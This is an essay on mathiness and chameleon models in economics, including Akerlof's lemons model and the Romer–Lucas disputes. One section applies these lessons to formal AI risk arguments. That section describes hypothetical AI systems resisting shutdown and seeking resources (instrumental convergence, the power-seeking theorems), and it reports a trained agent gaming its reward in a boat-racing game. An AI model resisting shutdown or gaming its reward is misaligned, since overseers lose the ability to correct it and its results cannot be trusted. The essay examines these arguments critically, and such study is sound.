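# Mathiness in economics and its lessons for formal arguments about AI risk

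## What does a theorem in a model tell us about the world?

Mathiness is the economist Paul Romer's word for writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves room for slippage between them. It is part of a much older argument among economists about how far a mathematical result about a simplified economy can support a claim about a real one. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now have a version of the same argument. Some have proved theorems about idealised agents and offered them as reasons to think that a capable enough AI system would resist shutdown, gather resources or escape human control, but critics doubt that the theorems support those conclusions.

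Much of the vocabulary for judging such disputes comes from the philosophy of economics. *Economic Models* (Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian, 1978) defined a model as "a story with a specified structure". The structure is a set of assumptions exact enough for mathematical reasoning, and a theorem is anything that follows logically from them. The story is the interpretation, which attaches words like "firm", "price" or "preference" to the symbols. Two models can have the same structure but different stories, in which case a theorem proved in one also holds in the other.

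The theory of the firm does not describe any particular firm, so Gibbard and Varian held that its statements are neither true nor false. If an economist specifies that the firm is General Motors and the prices are those of its cars, the result is what they called an applied model, and its statements can be accurate or badly wrong.

### A market in which nobody trades

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) presents a model small enough to work through in full. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In the model, one group of people owns all the used cars and another group might buy them. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so almost every car is worth more to a buyer. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

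At any price p up to 2, owners sell only if their car is worth no more than p to them, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p and average p/2. A buyer values a car of that average quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. Cutting the price does not help, because the best remaining cars leave the market and the average quality falls too. Above a price of 2, every car is on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. The theorem is that no trade takes place at any price, even though buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does.

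In his lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, David Autor (2004) retold the story with paintings worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to their owners. At a price of $50,000, the paintings on offer are worth $25,000 on average to their owners and $37,500 to buyers, so again nothing sells. He then changed one assumption, letting sellers get a free appraisal that buyers trust. Owners of the best paintings get one. Buyers then offer less for paintings without an appraisal, which pushes the owners of the next-best paintings to get one too, and so on until every painting of any value is appraised and sold. If an appraisal costs $5,000, only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners sell. The traders' tastes are the same throughout, so whether the market is empty or full depends on what sellers can credibly disclose.

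### Four questions to ask of a formal argument

Akerlof did not deny that used cars sell. He chose the car market because it is easy to picture, and went on to apply the model to health insurance for people over 65, to hiring and to credit in India. N. Emrah Aydinonat argues in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices* that deriving a model's result takes only logic, but claims about the world, such as these applications, need extra premises, each of which can be false even if the others are true. It helps to split the checking of these premises into four questions.

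1. Is the proof valid?
2. Do the words match the symbols?
3. Do the assumptions hold of the real system?
4. Is the conclusion proved the one the argument needs?

This list was arranged for this report and is not an established test, though most of its distinctions are old.

**The proof.** Akerlof's proof takes a few lines and anyone can check it, but other famous derivations have turned out to be wrong. In 1929 Harold Hotelling used a model of two sellers on a line to argue that competition draws them together in the middle. He meant this to explain why rival products are so alike. Fifty years later, as Aydinonat recounts, Claude d'Aspremont and two colleagues showed that the result does not follow, because the model has no equilibrium price once the sellers stand too close together. Software can now check a proof step by step. This is a real gain, but it settles only whether the conclusion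 follows from the assumptions, not the other three questions.

Akerlof's paper has a small example of the slippage between words and symbols that Romer complained about. Akerlof wrote that in the model economy dishonesty, meaning misrepresentation of quality, causes a loss of half a unit of utility per car. The arithmetic is right, because the average car is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and that half unit is lost when the sale falls through. But owners in the model don't lie, or say anything at all about their cars. They just know something that buyers don't. The loss comes from this hidden information. No symbol in the model stands for dishonesty, though a reader who already thinks car sellers are dishonest may well not notice.

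Hardly any economic model has assumptions that are exactly true, and Gibbard and Varian called it naive to suppose that economists believe otherwise. On their account, an economist who uses a model as an approximation hypothesizes that its assumptions are close enough to the truth to make its conclusions close enough too. This hypothesis is empirical, so no argument inside the model can support it.

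Milton Friedman had suggested judging a model by the accuracy of its conclusions and ignoring its assumptions. Gibbard and Varian objected that economists often use models to extrapolate to new situations. Nobody has yet seen whether the conclusions are accurate in those situations, so confidence in them has to rest on some link between accurate assumptions and accurate conclusions. Arguments about machines that nobody has built are extrapolations of this kind.

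Gibbard and Varian called a model a caricature when the modeller deliberately distorts reality to isolate one factor, rather than trying to approximate it. The test of a caricature is robustness, meaning that its conclusion still holds in a different caricature of the same thing. The prediction of total market collapse does poorly on this test. It fails under Autor's free appraisals and in the richer model of *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (1999), where consumers choose between new and used goods and the used market never shuts down. A milder effect remains in that model, where unreliable brands lose value faster and change hands less often.

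Robert Sugden pointed out in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that Akerlof gave no evidence for his key assumption, that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. Winand Emons and George Sheldon's *The Market for Used Cars* (2002) tested the assumption and the prediction separately, using records for all 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basel-City. If lemons dominate sales, as the model predicts, the cars on sale should be worse than average. Privately sold cars were 27 per cent more likely to have a defect at a safety inspection than a randomly chosen car with the same characteristics, while cars sold by dealers were 10 per cent less likely. If buyers know much less than sellers, as the model assumes, those who bought lemons should find out and soon resell. The chance of resale should therefore fall the longer someone keeps a car, and it did. Both the assumption and the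 prediction held up, but Emons and Sheldon concluded that the problem was not widespread. In their inspection records, dealer sales outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

Akerlof began with the puzzle of why a car loses so much value on leaving the showroom. An answer has to yield a discount, but the theorem yields no sales at all. As Sugden observed, the result taken literally is too strong to fit what it was supposed to explain. He read the model as an extreme picture of a tendency that, in real markets, lowers the quality of the cars on sale without stopping trade. That reading seems sensible, but the theorem does not prove it. Sugden thought that only inductive inference could get us from such a model to real markets, and that we can be more confident in the inference the more credible the model is as a world that could have existed.

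### The terms used in formal AI risk arguments

The models in arguments about AI risk mostly describe a single decision-maker instead of a market. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A gamble with a 30 per cent chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 3, so it beats a certain 2. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility on one fixed scale of value. Akerlof's traders are agents of this sort. The scale can rank outcomes in any order, so assuming that an agent maximises expected utility concerns how it pursues its ends and leaves open what those ends are, as Christian Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

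A Markov decision process is a model of an agent's choices over time. It has states, actions that move the agent between states (perhaps with some randomness), and a reward, which is a number attached to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state. An optimal policy yields the most reward possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

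In a toy model, a chess machine starts on, and at each step it can stay on or switch off permanently. Each step spent on earns a reward of 1, and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Staying on for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10, while switching off at the first chance earns 1, so the optimal policy is to stay on. If the reward is moved to the "off" state, staying on for ever earns nothing and switching off at the first chance earns 9, so the optimal policy is to switch off.

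Engineers also use the word "reward" for a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a system attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and is then adjusted in ways that should make it score better next time. Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system trained on a boat-racing game with game points as its reward. It steered in circles collecting points and did not win the race. We would have to study the finished system to learn whether it follows an optimal policy for its reward, as the agent in the mathematics does, because we can't infer this from the shared word.

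### Instrumental convergence

Most of the AI theorems are attempts to formalize an idea that began as an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it places a very low value on any action that leads to shutdown and will try to prevent it. The argument requires only that the robot has a goal and some ability to foresee consequences, not that it fears death. Omohundro argued similarly that such systems would protect their goals from alteration, except in a few odd cases, and would acquire space, time, matter and free energy, since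 having more of these helps with almost any goal.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name and wording. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, resources, better reasoning and better technology. He moves from this claim about usefulness to a prediction about behaviour, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.

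Bostrom attached several qualifications to the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent whose rivals already hold all the resources may find nothing worth acquiring. Where the thesis applies, it predicts what an agent will pursue but not the particular steps it will take. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This answers the objection that a very intelligent machine would be bound to want something decent.

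The informal argument persuaded some people and exasperated others. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro found its logic simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, and recalled audience members who stood up red in the face to dispute it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) presents the disagreement as a reason for doing mathematics. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power, while others suspected that this fear came from picturing machines as people. A theorem about Markov decision processes assumes nothing about human psychology, so if it shows a tendency to seek power, anthropomorphism cannot have produced that result.

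Stating the claim exactly also means deciding what "a wide range of final goals" means. The two-state chess machine has one reward that favours staying on and another that favours switching off, and nothing in the example makes either more typical. To say that most goals favour survival, we have to choose how to count goals or assign them probabilities. Tarsney does this by imagining an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

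Researchers in this area have mostly been careful not to overstate what their work shows. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and left it to future work to extend their results from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. Tarsney says that getting from "power is useful for most goals" to "advanced AI is catastrophically risky" requires two further premises: that developers will find it hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power, and that a system with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity. Bales and colleagues advise reading the arguments for catastrophic risk as attempts to show that it is plausible, not as proofs.

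## What did Paul Romer mean by mathiness?

Romer (2015) introduced the word in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, a five-page article that criticized some of the most admired people in the field, including his former adviser, Robert Lucas. He warned that readers find it hard to tell mathiness from real mathematical theory. They follow a proof of one thing and come away believing another. He feared that mathiness would drive out real theory, much as bad used cars drive out good ones in Akerlof's market for lemons.

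Romer's published definition also covered slippage between theoretical and empirical claims, but he soon dropped that part. In *Valid criticism of things I've written about mathiness*, he agreed with a blogger who had pointed out that mathiness doesn't depend on data.

Romer objected to a style that lets economists draw conclusions that don't follow from their assumptions. Many readers took the article for a general complaint about mathematics in economics, and Romer replied in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* with a true-or-false quiz about his own views, in which every statement was false. He did not think economists should use less mathematics, and he did not count mistakes in proofs or unrealistic models as mathiness. He even thought it worth exploring a model Lucas published in 2009, in which every piece of knowledge anyone will ever have is already known to someone alive today.

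Romer's standard of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, in which the word "capital" stands for a variable in the equations, for figures in the national accounts, and for machines and buildings that anyone can go and see. Gary Becker's theory of wages did the same for "human capital", meaning people's skills. Romer's example of the opposite was Joan Robinson, who in the same years waged what he called a campaign of academic politics against Solow's kind of theory. She was an awkward choice, because her own objection was about whether a word matches its symbol. Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt* points out that she objected that nobody can measure capital and add it up in the way such theories require. Romer did not answer this objection.

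### The quarrel over who pays for ideas

Romer's main examples come from a dispute about how to model new ideas. A mobile phone design is nonrival, meaning any number of factories can use it at once, whereas a machine can serve only one factory at a time. An idea is excludable to the extent that its owner can stop others from using it. Some growth theorists assume price-taking, in which every firm treats market prices as beyond its control. Romer thought this assumption leaves no money to pay for ideas.

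A numerical example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose a factory's output is A times the square root of the product of machines and workers, where A measures how good its design is. If A is 2, then 100 machines and 100 workers make 200 units, and one extra machine or worker would add about one unit. In a competitive equilibrium, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add. The machines therefore earn 100 units and the workers earn 100, which leaves nothing for whoever thought of the design. By Euler's theorem, such payments use up all the output whenever doubling the machines and workers doubles output.

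In a price-taking model, ideas have to be free to everyone, and people discover them only by accident. Romer began with such a model in his doctoral thesis, then switched to monopolistic competition, in which each firm has some control over the price of its product and an inventor can recover the cost of inventing. He also thought that the argument over pricing had distracted economists from the far larger gains from sharing ideas across a wider market. In his mobile phone example, a monopoly that doubles the price relative to cost destroys a quarter of the benefit to society, while widening the market from a village of 100 people to a connected world of 10 billion multiplies the benefit by 100 million.

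Romer accused the defenders of price-taking of using loose words to protect it because they had no good arguments for it. By "academic politics" he meant loyalty to a group of colleagues. The economist Brad DeLong took the politics more literally. In Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations*, he traced the attachment to price-taking to George Stigler, who worried that models of imperfect competition would give governments an excuse to meddle. Romer agreed about Stigler but said the current fight was a leftover with no effect on national policy.

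### Words that come loose from the symbols

The shortest example is one sentence in Lucas's 2009 paper, about knowledge held in books, blueprints and machines. Lucas wrote that economists can put such capital into a growth model, but are sure that this "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". In *Lucas on blueprints as physical capital*, Romer asked whether Lucas meant some models or all models. The claim is true for some models but not for all, because growth continues in models where firms keep adding new kinds of capital goods or better versions of old ones. Romer expected most readers to assume Lucas meant all models, without noticing the ambiguity.

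The macroeconomist David Andolfatto, who defended Lucas at length, thought the dispute was about wording. He asked in *In after mathiness of discontent* (2015) whether everyone could be friends if Lucas had written "not necessarily" instead of "not by itself". The words "by itself" make Lucas's sentence somewhat easier to defend, since growth in Romer's counterexamples comes from a steady stream of new or better goods and arguably not from capital alone. But whether the sentence is true depends on an unstated "all" or "some", which is a clear case of slippage, and Andolfatto's rewording removes it. DeLong made the same criticism in Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, saying that Lucas had taken something true of one class of models and stated it as true in general.

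Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott's 2010 paper on international investment includes an input to production called "location". Location has no unit of measurement, and McGrattan and Prescott set its quantity in proportion to a country's population. Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as a five-year-old child. McGrattan and Prescott had explained in an earlier paper that locations correspond to markets and that "some measure of people defines a market". That doesn't explain why one more child should mean one more place to produce things.

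Romer continued his criticism in *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*, with less success. McGrattan and Prescott also use "technology capital", such as a brand, and give the Wal-Mart brand as an example of one unit. Romer reasoned that Wal-Mart must need one unit for each location, and therefore one for each American, or more than 300 million in total. He said the passage was impossible to understand. But he had just quoted their statement that a firm can use technology capital in many locations simultaneously, which means a single brand can serve all 300 million locations without contradiction.

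Noah Smith, an economics blogger, doubted that "location" was much worse than the terms Romer admired. He pointed out that nobody can buy or sell human capital separately from other things, so its value is hard to measure too. Romer offered to bet $10,000 that "location" would never lead to a revision of official American statistics. Romer would probably win, but the bet is about whether the concept is useful, not whether the word fits the equations.

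Romer's third case concerns the word "competitive". *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (Boldrin and Levine, 2002) models growth in which innovation does not rely on monopoly power. In the 2008 version that Romer attacked, the innovator starts out as the only seller of the new good, yet Boldrin and Levine assume that this seller takes the price as given. As Waldmann (2015) observed in *Thoughts on Eulers Theorem Denialism*, "price-taking" can mean either that firms treat prices as fixed or that no single firm can affect them. The two meanings are equivalent for rational profit-maximising firms. Boldrin and Levine's innovator is a price-taker only in the first sense, because a sole seller can affect the price.

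Boldrin and Levine have a reasonable defence. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015) suggests that Romer was thinking of ideas that are easy to copy, like software, while Boldrin and Levine were thinking of ideas that are hard to copy, like the skills of a tennis champion. If copies are scarce, the first few can sell for more than they cost to make, even in a competitive market. Romer held that any such profit is a payment for the scarce thing, not for the idea. In *Reactions to "Denialism"*, he compared economists who assume competitive equilibrium but deny what Euler's theorem implies to physicists who accept thermodynamics but believe in perpetual motion. The two positions are closer than the insults suggest, because an innovator can earn money in a competitive market by owning the first copy, and whether to call this "being paid for an idea" is partly a choice of words. Boldrin and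 Levine could have avoided much of the trouble by saying which kind of competition they meant.

### Growth that depends on the order of two limits

Romer looked most closely at a 2014 paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll. In their model, people become more productive by meeting others who know more. Growth can continue for ever only if there is always someone more knowledgeable to learn from, so Lucas and Moll assumed that knowledge has no upper limit at the start. Romer called such an economy a P economy, and in his version growth settles at 2 per cent a year.

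The assumption is hard to justify because it means somebody already knows everything worth discovering. Lucas and Moll therefore offered an alternative they called "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out bounded but new knowledge arrives from outside at an "arbitrarily low frequency". Romer called economies of this kind B economies and wrote β for the arrival rate. If β is 0.01 a year, new knowledge typically takes about 100 years to arrive. Every B economy eventually turns into a P economy, but the lower β is, the longer this takes.

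A crude version shows the difficulty. Suppose that growth is zero until exactly 1/β years have passed, and 2 per cent from then on. (In Romer's own calculations the change is gradual.)

| Years until new knowledge arrives (1/β) | Growth in year 300 | Growth in year 3,000 | Growth in year 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

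Anyone who moves far enough to the right along a row reaches 2 per cent. This is the limit as time goes to infinity while β stays fixed. Lucas and Moll relied on it when they wrote that the frequency of innovations does not affect the growth rate. Anyone who moves far enough down a column reaches zero, which is the limit as β shrinks while the date stays fixed. In symbols, with g for the growth rate and T for the date,

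lim(β→0) lim(T→∞) g = 2%, but lim(T→∞) lim(β→0) g = 0%.

Because the order of the limits matters, there is no single answer to what happens as β goes to zero and T goes to infinity together. In the online *Appendix* to his article, Romer stated a stronger result. For any date, however distant, and any growth rate above zero, however small, there is an arrival rate so low that growth stays below the chosen rate at every moment up to that date. His plots show growth in year 300 falling from nearly 2 per cent to nearly zero as β falls. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 300 years makes an economy about 380 times larger, so the difference would be hard to miss. All observations happen at some particular date, so the two kinds of economy are not observationally equivalent in any ordinary sense.

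The blog Information Transfer Economics (2015) accused Romer himself of mathiness. It argued that taking β to zero first describes an economy where new knowledge never arrives, which is unlike any real economy. It also argued that the arrival rate is a fact about the world while the choice of starting year is arbitrary, so the sensible case is an economy observed long after new knowledge began to arrive. In that case growth is indeed close to 2 per cent. But this defence adds the condition that the date is late compared with 1/β, which an "arbitrarily low" arrival rate does not guarantee. The defence therefore also needs an argument that real economies meet this condition.

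Lucas and Moll kept the passage even though Romer and others had told them about the problem before publication. Romer was more forgiving about a plain mistake in Lucas's 2009 paper. A proof in that paper requires the ratio α/γ to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implies that α equals γ + δ. Since all three numbers are positive, the ratio must be greater than 1. Romer called this an oversight that anyone could make and said explicitly that it was not mathiness. It worried him that no colleague, referee or editor had caught it.

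### Piketty, Zucman and the saving rate

Romer's last example was a 2014 paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman on the history of wealth. They used a formula in which the ratio of wealth to income settles at s/g, the saving rate divided by the growth rate. With saving at 10 per cent and growth at 3 per cent, wealth settles at about 3.3 years' income. If growth halves, the ratio doubles to 6.7.

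Both income and saving in this formula are net, meaning that they exclude spending on replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith had noticed that if growth slows and the net saving rate stays the same, people must be saving a larger share of their gross income. With depreciation at 3 per cent a year, that share rises from 18 to 25 per cent. Romer split the doubling into three factors that multiply to 2. Slower growth with no change in the gross saving rate multiplies the ratio by 1.333, the higher gross saving rate by 1.375, and the change in the ratio of gross to net income by 1.091. So slower growth alone raises the ratio by a third, and most of the remainder depends on people choosing to save more as growth slows.

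When Romer asked DeLong why he hadn't joined in this criticism, DeLong replied that Krusell and Smith were the mathy ones. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, he noted that they had first set depreciation at 10 per cent a year, against Piketty's estimates of 1 to 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, depreciation would have used up 70 per cent of France's output before the First World War, when capital was worth about seven years' output. With a fixed gross saving rate, halving growth from 3 to 1.5 per cent raises the ratio of capital to gross output by 13 per cent when depreciation is 10 per cent, but by 43 per cent when it is 2 per cent. Krusell and Smith later lowered their figure to 5 per cent.

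DeLong was right to object to the 10 per cent, but neither side in this dispute fits Romer's definition well. Piketty and Zucman said that their saving rate was net and gave the formula for the gross version too, so their words matched their symbols. Which saving rate holds steady is an empirical question. Krusell and Smith's fault, if DeLong is right, was a bad input. By then "mathiness" was coming to mean almost any misuse of mathematics. Smith called Romer's examples a loose collection of hand-waving, dubious definitions, bad assumptions and errors, and DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, counted six distinct complaints under the label.

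### Imaginary shocks

Romer (2016) broadened his criticism in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, arguing that the study of recessions and inflation had gone backwards for three decades. One influential family of models attributes recessions to falls in a residual, the part of output growth that growth in inputs can't explain. Romer renamed the residual "phlogiston", after the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Later models added other forces that nobody can observe directly, and he renamed these too, calling one a troll who changes wages at random and another a gremlin who changes prices.

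Romer's technical complaint was about identification, the problem of working out what causes what when everything in the data affects everything else. The data can't settle this alone, so the modeller has to add assumptions, such as a value for a parameter. Romer called these inputs "facts with unknown truth value" because the estimation treats them as true without testing them. A modeller can adjust the assumed value of a seemingly unimportant parameter until the important ones come out as expected.

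The test case was the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation after Paul Volcker took charge in 1979. The Fed raised its interest rate, after subtracting inflation, from roughly zero to about 5 per cent. Two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8 per cent, and inflation fell. When Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters fitted a well-known model to data that included those years, however, they found that "monetary policy shocks" explained only a small part of the movements in output and inflation. Romer thought it absurd to look at the Volcker years and doubt that monetary policy matters.

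In such models, however, a policy shock is a departure from the central bank's usual response to the economy. If the Fed raised rates because inflation was high, and the model counts this as the usual response, policy could matter a great deal while shocks explain very little. Romer answered in *Trouble with Macroeconomics, Update* that calling Volcker's decision a response to inflation doesn't make it unimportant. That is true, but the sentences he had quoted from Smets and Wouters were about shocks. He came close to the kind of slippage he had criticised in Lucas when he went from "monetary policy shocks" to "monetary policy".

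Romer also tried to explain how a mathematical field goes wrong, drawing on the physicist Lee Smolin's criticism of string theory. In his account, a few researchers earn admiration for real achievements, the admiration turns into deference, and colleagues begin to follow the leaders rather than the facts. Kocherlakota (2016) also wanted macroeconomics to rest more on evidence, and hoped that a group of young economists would take the risks needed to change it, as Lucas, Prescott and their colleagues had in the 1970s.

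### Does the charge need a motive?

Romer often went beyond the text to say why somebody wrote it. In *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*, he claimed that Lucas included the sentence about books to hide a flaw in his model. Since the model puts no upper limit on what people know, it contains someone whose knowledge makes them a googolplex (a number too large to write out in full) times as productive as the average worker. This person can pass the knowledge on only by meeting people. If they could write a book, everyone would read it and output would explode. This is a good objection to the model, and anyone can check it, but rereading the text can't settle whether Lucas wrote the sentence to distract readers from the flaw.

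Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist who broadly sided with Romer, thought that Romer's motives were irrelevant. Romer agreed in *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, and accepted that the discussion should stick to the internal logic of the models. In the same post, though, he treated anonymous attacks on his character as evidence that he was right. He reasoned that if he were wrong, his opponents would have defended the papers openly. This is weak evidence, because anonymous commenters are rude about both sound and unsound criticism. Andolfatto did defend Lucas openly, which by Romer's reasoning should have been slight evidence that Romer was wrong. Direct replies from the economists Romer named are hard to find.

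We can show the slippage without knowing anyone's motives. Andolfatto could propose a repair to Lucas's sentence without knowing why Lucas wrote it, and whatever Lucas and Moll intended, the two limits in their model differ. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* reports a useful test of how much a slip matters from the economist Chris House, who says hand-waving is tolerable only on side issues. Lucas's sentence about books is a passing remark about other people's models. The claim of observational equivalence is more serious, because Lucas and Moll used it to excuse an assumption that their result depends on.

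Romer's charge of academic politics is much harder to establish. In Digitopoly's *Mathiness*, the economist Joshua Gans thought Romer's claim that sloppy theory is spreading was worth testing, but found his claim that it serves a political purpose less clear. Gans suspected that, at least outside macroeconomics, the cause was competition for space in top journals, which rewards big papers over careful ones. Smith thought that nearly all macroeconomic theory was loose in this way and always had been. If so, finding looseness in papers that favour price-taking is little evidence of a campaign for price-taking. Romer would have needed to show that such looseness is less common in papers on his own side, but he took his examples of bad growth theory from his opponents.

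## How do theoretical models come to be used as descriptions of the world?

Romer tolerated unrealistic assumptions as long as the words matched the symbols. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford University, criticized how economists use such assumptions in an essay that was circulating in English by March 2014. A Spanish translation, *Camaleones* (2014), came out later that year, and the journal *Economica* published the English version as *Chameleons* (2020). Pfleiderer accepted that economists have to simplify, but complained that they often build a model on doubtful assumptions and then apply its conclusions to the real economy without properly asking whether the assumptions hold there. He called such a model a chameleon because its defenders present it as a guide to policy until someone questions the assumptions, and then describe it as only a model.

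### From the bookshelf to policy

Pfleiderer used the term "bookshelf model" for a model that only shows what follows from a set of assumptions. He did not mean it as an insult, because such models can sharpen intuition or serve as parts for later models. He counted Modigliani and Miller's theorem about corporate debt among the useful ones.

The problem starts with how people cite theoretical models. In Pfleiderer's example, an economist, Q, publishes a model with the conclusion X, and others write that "Q shows that X". The economist Nicolai Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, picked out this passage as the essence of Pfleiderer's essay. "Q shows that X" is short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", but some readers begin to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic objects to the assumptions, X's supporters reply that all models have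 unrealistic assumptions, or that X is an empirical question that deserves to be taken seriously until tests reject it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since Q may have wanted only to explore an idea, and the people who rely on X may never have read the assumptions.

One of Pfleiderer's cases is the belief that short-term debt disciplines bank managers. In a model by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, a bank manager has a special skill at collecting loans and can threaten to stop using it unless the bank's funders pay more. If depositors can withdraw their money at any time, first come, first served, such a threat would start a run on the bank, so the manager doesn't make it. Pfleiderer praised Diamond and Rajan for not claiming that their model describes real banks. But the Squam Lake Report, a set of proposals for financial reform, stated as a fact that short-term debt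 makes bank managers more productive, and gave no source. People who told Pfleiderer the same thing usually cited this model and a similar one.

Pfleiderer then asked who would run. Insured depositors have no reason to, and some of a large bank's other short-term lenders hold collateral. He also pointed out that JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on bad trades in 2012 and its creditors didn't run. They presumably wouldn't have run if its chief executive had demanded an extra $6.2 billion in bonuses, so fear of a run can't explain why executives don't make such demands. The comparison isn't exact, since creditors might take a demand as a sign of more to come. Pfleiderer also conceded that JPMorgan's creditors may have been counting on a government rescue, and we can't infer much from the example about small banks with uninsured depositors. But these are all questions about banks, and we can't answer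 them with Diamond and Rajan's proof.

### Choosing assumptions to get the answer

It is easy to choose assumptions to get the conclusion one wants, much as a careless or dishonest researcher might choose data. Pfleiderer calls this "theoretical cherry picking."

Suppose an office holds 16 one-hour meetings a week, and a manager wants a model in which 16 is the best number. The manager assumes that meetings save time by improving coordination but that each one saves less than the last, so that m meetings save b√m hours. The net gain, b√m − m, is largest when m = b²/4, which equals 16 if b is 8. By assuming b = 8, the manager can prove that 16 meetings bring a net gain of 16 hours, while 9 or 25 bring only 15.

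The proof is valid, and it sounds reasonable that each extra meeting helps less. But the 8 came from the conclusion, and nobody measured it. The manager also left out e-mail, which might do the same work in less time.

A second manager could assume that m meetings save 16 ln(m) hours, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best number is again 16. The two models give different answers only when something changes, such as the length of a meeting. If every meeting takes two hours, the best number is 4 in the first model and 8 in the second. We can't tell from the office's 16 meetings which model to believe, or whether the office holds that many only out of habit.

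Pfleiderer described how this kind of model can lead to circular reasoning. Someone assumes that offices don't waste time, concludes that 16 meetings must be best, and infers that the assumptions that make 16 best must be roughly right. Someone else then cites the model to warn that cutting meetings would be harmful. The circularity is obvious when the steps are in one paragraph, but in practice they tend to be in different papers by different people.

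Working backwards from a conclusion X can be useful, because it can show what would have to be true for X to hold. But it is a mistake to count the resulting model as evidence for X. If a skilled theorist could have built a model for X whether or not X is true, we learn almost nothing about whether X is true from the fact that one exists.

Sugden suspects cherry picking when assumptions fit together badly, for example when people are brilliant calculators in one decision and follow crude rules of thumb in the next. The meetings model would pass this test, so the test catches only clumsy cases. Large models are even harder to check. Pfleiderer noted that a doubtful assumption stands out in a simple model but is easily lost among many others, where it is also hard to tell how much the result depends on it. After an author defended an assumption badly at one conference, Pfleiderer heard a discussant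 advise the author to make the assumption and move on.

### Checking a model against what we already know

Pfleiderer's remedy is to put a model through a "real-world filter" before applying it. This means asking whether its assumptions agree with what we know, whether it omits anything we know to be important, and whether it has people doing things they probably can't do. A government planning to auction radio frequencies, for example, should discard any model in which all the bidders are identical and equally well informed.

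Some economists would rather wait for a formal test than reject a model for its assumptions. To answer them, Pfleiderer invented a deliberately silly theory of why banks should borrow heavily and in complicated ways. In the theory, bank managers have limited attention, and complicated debts take up some of it, which leaves them less for spotting chances to cheat the shareholders. The theory is testable, since it implies that banks' debts should get more complicated when chances to cheat increase. No one has tested it, and Pfleiderer thought no one should bother, because if boards of directors used debt this way, one of them would surely have mentioned it by now.

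Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, replied that economists should test doubtful models rigorously wherever possible, rather than use a filter to reject them in advance. This seems right where a good test exists, because the background knowledge a filter relies on can be mistaken. But to test whether short-term debt disciplines managers, we would need an outside event that changed how banks borrow without changing much else, and such events are rare. When people told Pfleiderer that the question was empirical, he asked them to describe the test, and most had nothing to suggest. Regulators have to set rules for banks before the question is settled.

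The filter has no fixed threshold, and sensible people will set it differently. Paul Krugman, quoted in the blog post *カメレオン* (himaginary, 2014), suggested asking whether an assumption is "realistic enough for what I'm trying to do". Another blog post, *Chameleon models* (mathbabe, 2014), suggests that assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. On both views, the threshold depends on how the model is used, so a model that is good enough for a seminar may not be good enough for a banking law.

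### Friedman and the billiard player

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, offered a way to avoid such judgements. No theory has completely realistic assumptions, so he proposed judging a theory only by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose, or better than those of its rivals. He thought that the most important theories tend to have very inaccurate assumptions, though he added that inaccurate assumptions don't make a theory important. In his example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and solves them instantly. Good players shoot as if they did this, though none of them do.

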